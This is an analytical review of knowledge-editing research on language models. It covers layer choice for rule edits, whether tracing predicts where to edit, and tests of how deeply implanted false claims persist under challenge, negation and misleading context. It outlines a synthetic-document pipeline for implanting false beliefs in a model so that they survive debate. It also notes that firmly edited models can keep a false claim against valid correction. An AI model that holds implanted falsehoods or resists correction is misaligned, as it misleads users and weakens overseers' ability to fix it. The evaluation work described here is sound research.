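With three separate updates, editing the traced layers instead of the usual ones raised instance portability by 13.3 points on Qwen2-7B and 4.9 points on LLaMA-3. The gain on Qwen2-7B is probably real, but the one on LLaMA-3 could easily be chance. Combining the formula and description updates added less than one point to instance portability on either model, and 2.8 and 1.6 points to rule understanding. These gains are too small to show that formulas and descriptions should share an update.

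### Test prompts that repeat the edit

Part of the jump in rule understanding may come from overlap between the edits and the tests. One published test for the geometric mean checks whether the new rule carries over to a description. Its prompt, "The geometric mean of two numbers can be described as", is the exact prompt DMLE uses to edit the description.

This tests whether the change spread to another form if the model was edited with only the formula, but it repeats the reliability test if the model was edited with DMLE. The paper labels this test rule portability, and it presumably counts towards rule understanding. Wang and colleagues built their samples from a common template, so the same overlap may affect many of the 200 rules. If it does, the overlap also helped the two versions that edit all three forms in the usual layers.

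Instance portability is better evidence because the test uses different numbers from the edit. After the edit, GPT-J wrote √(12 + 13) = √25 = 5, so it put the new numbers into the new formula, although the answer is the same as in the edited instance.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

DMLE assumes that the best place to change a form of knowledge is where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption for facts in 2023, a year before their paper on belief revision. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to change them at nine different layers. For each edit, they calculated how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

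rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

An edit that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, would score 0.9.

Tracing did not show where to edit, because a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how easily the fact could be changed there. At layer 6, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

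These figures make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

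They suggest this happens because a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A fact stored in one place may therefore be easy to change in several places.

DMLE's success in the traced layers also doesn't prove that the model held its rules there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at randomly chosen places in a model and found that such edits could change its behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

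Later results are more favourable to tracing as a rough guide. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that tracing picked better layers than random choice, but their own method usually did better. For each layer, that method compares the weight change that would strengthen the old answer with the one that would strengthen the new answer, and it selects the layer where the two are most closely aligned. It was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying an edit in every layer.

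Datta and colleagues also found that a single fixed layer worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On one set of questions, LLaMA-2-7B scored 96.7% with a fixed layer and 96.9% with the best layer for each question. Which layers worked well depended mainly on the model and much less on the dataset. These results matter for DMLE because, if they also held for rules, formulas and instances wouldn't need different layers. But they tested factual questions and biographical text, and none of their edits required the model to calculate an answer.

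### What the ablation adds

DMLE's ablation is some evidence against extending the objection of Hase and colleagues to rules. Moving the updates to the traced layers improved instance portability by 13.3 points on Qwen2-7B, which would be surprising if tracing were useless. Hase and colleagues examined whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact, whereas Wang and colleagues choose layers for a whole form by averaging over 200 rules. That average could be informative even if the trace of a single rule is not. Hase and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

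However, moving to the traced layers both put the updates where tracing had found peaks and gave the instance its own layers, separate from those of the other two forms. Either change could explain the improvement.

A fairer test would swap the two groups, editing instances in the early layers and formulas and descriptions in the middle ones. The swapped version should do clearly worse than DMLE if the traced locations matter, and about as well if the benefit comes from editing the forms in separate layers. Two randomly chosen groups of layers would be another useful control. Wang and colleagues report neither test. Their ablation also doesn't measure locality, so it doesn't show whether editing a second group of layers does more damage to other knowledge.

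Testing different layers directly might also show why DMLE did poorly on LLaMA-3. Wang and colleagues suggest that DMLE may have inherited the weakness from MEMIT, which also did badly on this model. But in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) got MEMIT to work well on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. They tried every group of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts and kept the best, which was layers 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3 (99% of edits succeeded) and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (100%).

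By contrast, the traces of formulas and descriptions point to later layers in LLaMA-3 (7–9) than in Qwen2.5-7B (3–5). DMLE may therefore have edited LLaMA-3 too late in the network. The comparison isn't exact, because Park and Jo edited facts, mostly with single-token answers, while rules need longer answers. But long answers can't be the whole problem, since DMLE reproduced 96.5% of them in Qwen2.5-7B.

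Park and Jo also compared tracing effects with editing success layer by layer in two diffusion language models, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. In the second model, edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. They therefore chose layers by trying edits, and used tracing only to study where the model recalls a fact. Trying edits at different layers for a few dozen rules, separately for formulas, descriptions and instances, would show whether each form has its own best layers.

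## Testing whether the rule survives challenge

After an edit, a model may give 6 as the geometric mean of 20 and 16, write √(a + b) when asked for the formula, and still return to √(ab) as soon as a user asks whether it is sure. Most of the tests described so far would miss this, because they ask for the new answer without giving the model any reason to doubt it. Slocum and colleagues, who implanted the inverse cube law of gravity, built a set of tests for this problem. They measure belief depth, which is the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. It has three parts:

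- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it.
- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

### Synthetic document finetuning

The study's main editing method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on thousands of invented texts that treat the claim as true.

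1. **Describe the world.** The researchers write a "universe context" for the claim, as explained earlier.
2. **Plan the documents.** A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type.
3. **Write and revise.** The language model writes each document, criticises it and revises it. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.
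4. **Mix.** The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and add 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. **Train.** The model learns to predict the next word of all these texts, as in its original training, but through LoRA. The marker itself doesn't count towards the training loss.

Without the marker and the web texts, edited models often mentioned the implanted claim in answers where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could bring up the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Even with both, edited models mentioned their implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did. A locality test that only checks whether an answer is correct could miss this, because the careers advice may otherwise be correct.

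The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts from one to 20,000. Using more prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that models need training in using a fact, and it suggests that 40,000 paraphrases of the geometric mean formula would be a poor training set.

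### The claims and the methods

The researchers chose 24 false claims and sorted them by how plausible the model would find them.

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and repairs itself |
| Events before the end of the model's training data | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
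| Events after the end of the training data | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The researchers implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared synthetic document finetuning with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which changes MLP weights directly. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

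AlphaEdit maps a short subject to a short object, so the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence facts. Some of these facts still had long subjects, such as an amendment in a particular state and year, so the comparison may underrate AlphaEdit for a rule as compact as the geometric mean formula. AlphaEdit also received far less text than the finetuned model. But having too few rewordings doesn't seem to explain its poor results, since using up to 100 versions of each fact on a smaller Llama model didn't consistently improve them.

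Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the judge. The paper reports its main results in bar charts without printed values, so readers can tell which method did best more reliably than they can tell exactly how much the methods differed.

### Using the claim without being asked about it

Three tests measured generality. The paper illustrates them with the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

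- **Downstream tasks:** the model has to do a job that involves the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications:** the model has to answer a question about a consequence of the claim, such as which temperature safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- **Fermi estimates:** the model has to make a rough calculation whose result depends on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

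Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both led the model to use the implanted claims in all three tests, although both did worse on egregious claims in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed all three. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. After finetuning, the model recommended that a finance degree include courses in psychology and cited the invented research behind the claim. After AlphaEdit, it discussed the same choice in general terms without mentioning the claim.

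Scores on different tests are hard to compare because the judge followed different instructions. In the causal test, a reply that mentioned neither the false claim nor the true one usually counted as agreeing with the truth. In the Fermi test, such a reply counted as ambiguous and was left out of the score. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 30 use the false claim, 10 use the true one and 60 use neither. The model would score 30% on the causal test (30 out of 100) and 75% on the Fermi test (30 out of 40), even though it behaved the same way in both.

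For a mathematical rule, a program can replace the judge. A developer could ask an edited model to write a function called "geometric_mean", then run the function on 20 and 16. It should return √(20 + 16), or 6. The developer could also ask for a function that calculates average growth, without naming the geometric mean. If investments grow by 20% one year and 10% the next, the average growth factor is still √(1.2 × 1.1), or about 1.149, because the edit only redefined a term. If the function returned √(1.2 + 1.1), or about 1.517, the edit would have spread too far.

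### Instructions to doubt, critique and debate

To measure robustness, the researchers first asked open questions about each claim and then applied three kinds of pressure.

| Pressure | Prompting | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt states that the model has just learned something false and should answer from first principles | Large drop | Slight drop |
| The model has to find what is false in a text that agrees with the claim | Large drop | Usually misses the falsehood, except for the least plausible claims |
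| A second model argues against the claim over four turns | Often gives up the claim | Keeps most claims, and often argues back |

AlphaEdit also did badly under pressure, but it had rarely implanted the claims well in the first place.

A claim's plausibility mattered most in the critique test. Before any editing, Llama rated each claim's plausibility. These ratings predicted how well the claims survived the critique test with a fit of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.18 for answers to open questions. Testing with open questions alone would therefore be misleading about the least plausible claims.

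Contradictory evidence was much more effective than argument at dislodging the implanted claims. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned models stopped asserting many of these claims. But for most kinds of claim, a search result that supported the falsehood led the unedited model to assert it about as often. The models thus seem to rely heavily on any authoritative text in their context, whatever they learned in training.

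This is a practical problem for legal rules. A model that has learned about a new twelve-month suspension may search the web and find an old page that gives six months. It could then go back to answering six months, even if it had defended the new rule in every debate.

### Could the model be playing a role?

A model can also pass many of these tests by acting as if a claim were true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing. The post suggests testing harmful claims, which a model might refuse to role-play.

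Slocum and colleagues told the unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on open questions but badly once they also told it to examine its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the finetuned model did, both for subtle claims and for events before the end of the training data. So finetuning seems to do more than teach the model to play a role, at least for claims it finds plausible. The paper doesn't report the same gap for egregious claims, which include a false law of gravity.

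### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect conflicts between a claim and its other knowledge. To test this, the researchers varied how long Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, using four methods and up to about 1,200 tokens. They also instructed the model to look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently weakened the implanted claims. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one reply, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

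By contrast, in the study described earlier, ROME's factual edits to the same model mostly disappeared after reasoning. The two experiments used different facts and questions, but their results suggest that the editing method strongly affects whether a change survives reasoning.

The reasoning experiment included only six of the 24 claims, and the inverse cube law wasn't one of them. The result may not carry over to a formula, since a model working through a physics problem has many chances to recall the textbook equation.

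### Truth probes

The last set of tests uses truth probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations for a statement and predict whether the statement is true. Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe.

They trained the standard probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, using activations from layer 35 of the 70B model. Then they applied it to the implanted claims and counted how often it labelled the false version true and the true version false. This happened often after both prompting and finetuning, except with the most egregious claims.

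Prompting did so well on this probe that a high score is weak evidence of robustness. A prompted model gives up many claims under pressure, even though those claims had looked true in its activations. The standard probe may detect which statement the model currently treats as true, but not how firmly the model holds it.

The adversarial probe is a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 topics they had not edited. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The implanted true claims make it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising which topics appeared in the synthetic documents.

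The probe still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events just before. Its detections don't prove that the model represented the claims as false, because the probe may have used traces of the synthetic documents' style, which included unusually many words that express surprise.

### The inverse cube law

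The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law is the only one of the 24 that gives a formula with an answer for every case, so it is the closest the study comes to a rule edit. After synthetic document finetuning, the model used the law to solve physics problems, and the edit also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

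The edited model could therefore still produce either law, depending on how the task was worded. A developer who tested only the physics problems would have concluded that the new law had replaced the old one.

The paper doesn't give separate scores for this claim. In the main charts, each claim is an unlabelled dot, and the transcripts in the appendices are about the Fibonacci claim and a vote on abortion in Kansas. Readers therefore can't tell how often the model used or rejected the cube law.

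One published example of the statements used with the truth probes also contradicts itself. It calls gravity an "inverse square" law but gives the formula with r³. This may be a misprint. If the test included similar items, the probe's results on them would be meaningless, because each item would combine the description of one law with the formula of another.

The result shows that an edited rule can work in calculations and still fail when the model is challenged. It can't show how common this is among rules, or whether the edit failed because the claim was a rule. The other egregious claims, such as a false account of the Berlin Wall, contained no formula but were also fragile as a group, so implausibility is a more likely cause than the form of the claim. If so, a new drink-driving penalty should be much easier to implant firmly than a new law of gravity, because a twelve-month suspension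 is easy to believe. Testing this would require several rules and several single facts at each level of plausibility.

The critique test also assumes that the text contains a mistake. A model that fully accepted the cube law would have to reject this assumption or find fault with something else. A good control would give the model a correct text with the same instruction. If the model also rejected the correct formula for the arithmetic mean, its rejection of an edited formula would be much weaker evidence that the edit had failed.

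A rule also allows a more exact test than the study used. Doubling the distance between two masses reduces the force to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the cube law. A researcher could ask the model for this fraction before, during and after a debate to see exactly when it changes laws.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

A challenge as simple as adding "not" to a question can expose a weak edit, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They tested nine recent editing methods on four datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

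In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as it should, but it also tends to answer "English" after "is not". The researchers also reversed the edit, and the typical answer stayed the same in all four combinations of edit and prompt.

| Statement used for the edit | End of the test question | Typical answer | Correct? |
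|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother language is English | "is" | English | Yes |
| Her mother language is English | "is not" | English | No |
| Her mother language is not English | "is not" | English | Yes |
| Her mother language is not English | "is" | English | No |

All nine methods failed the negated questions on all four datasets. They scored very highly on questions whose answer was the new fact, but did much worse on true-or-false questions about statements of that fact.

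Liu and colleagues suspect that these edits create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer and largely ignore the words between them. This is plausible because most of the methods change what the model computes at the last token of the subject, and the state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. Later layers would have to use the negation to reverse the answer, and nothing in the edit trains them to do so.

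The paper's broader conclusion, that the whole basis of model editing is in doubt, goes further than this evidence, which leaves out methods that store new facts in an external memory and look them up. A failure on negated questions could also partly reflect a weakness the models had before editing, so an editor should also ask negated questions about unedited facts.

For the geometric mean, for example, one could test the model by asking which of √(ab) and √(a + b) is the formula, and then asking which is not. An open prompt such as "The geometric mean of 20 and 16 is not" would be useless because almost every number is a correct answer.

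| What the model has learned | Formula chosen as correct | Formula chosen as incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The new rule | √(a + b) | √(ab) |
| Only the old rule | √(ab) | √(a + b) |
| A shortcut from the name to the new formula | √(a + b) | √(a + b) |

The first question alone can't distinguish the new rule from the shortcut. For the true-or-false version, half the statements should be true under the new rule ("The geometric mean of 20 and 16 is 6") and half false ("The geometric mean of 20 and 16 is about 17.9"). Otherwise a model that always answers "true" could score well.

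### Context that brings back the old answer

Mentioning the old answer can also undo an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, ROME changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model answers correctly, but it returns to "Joe Biden" when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

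If x is the ordinary question, o the old answer, o* the new one and a the added context, an edit is superficial when

F*(x) = o*, but F*(a + x) = o,

where F* is the edited model and a + x means that the context comes before the question. The researchers used three kinds of context: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains it. The table shows how often the old answer came back in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

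| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

AlphaEdit had a reliability of 100% on all three sets of cases, so the usual test did not detect these failures. Xie and colleagues first ran a larger set of cases and kept those that met their definition of superficial editing. This selection raises the failure rates, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary edit would fail. The ranking of the editors may also depend on which edited models were used for the selection.

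They traced much of the problem to attention blocks in later layers, which carried information about the old answer to the prompt's last token. In earlier layers, the added context also weakened the new answer at the subject's last token. This makes sense for editors such as ROME and AlphaEdit, which change MLP weights but not attention blocks.

For example, a test for the geometric mean could ask "Is √(ab) the formula for the geometric mean?" and then, in the same prompt, ask for the geometric mean of 20 and 16. An answer of 6 passes, and an answer of about 17.9 means the old rule has returned. The other contexts could be the formula √(ab) written several times, or a paragraph about taking the square root of a product.

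The context should mention the old rule without giving a good reason to use it. If a user pastes in a textbook page that defines the geometric mean as √(ab) and asks for an answer based on that page, the helpful reply is 17.9, and answering 6 would ignore the request.

### How much resistance an application needs

Many applications need a model to use a rule correctly but not to defend it in a debate. For example, a program that calculates drink-driving penalties might send the model an alcohol reading and get back a licence suspension, with no chance for anyone to argue. Prompting did well on the study's tests of using the rule, so its weakness when the rule is challenged may not matter for such a program.

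Too much resistance can be harmful. If an editor mistypes a rule and implants a suspension of twelve years instead of twelve months, a user who quotes the statute should be able to change the model's answer. When contradicted, some finetuned models in the study spoke vaguely of a "nuanced understanding" and kept the false claim, which would be the wrong response to a valid correction. Firmly implanted rules could also be harder to replace the next time the law changes, although the study didn't test this.

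The geometric mean edit poses another problem because it redefines a term. If a user asks whether mathematicians normally define the geometric mean as √(a + b), the correct answer is still no. A model can give that answer and still use the new formula when asked for a calculation, so a judge should not automatically count the answer as a loss of the rule.

Some of the challenges, however, arise in ordinary use. A driver who doesn't know that the law has changed may well write, "I've heard it's six months. How long will I lose my licence?" Another user may ask whether a statement about the penalty is true, and a reasoning model will work through the problem before replying. An edit for a public legal assistant has to pass tests based on these situations, but its developer could reasonably skip the hostile debate and the truth probes.
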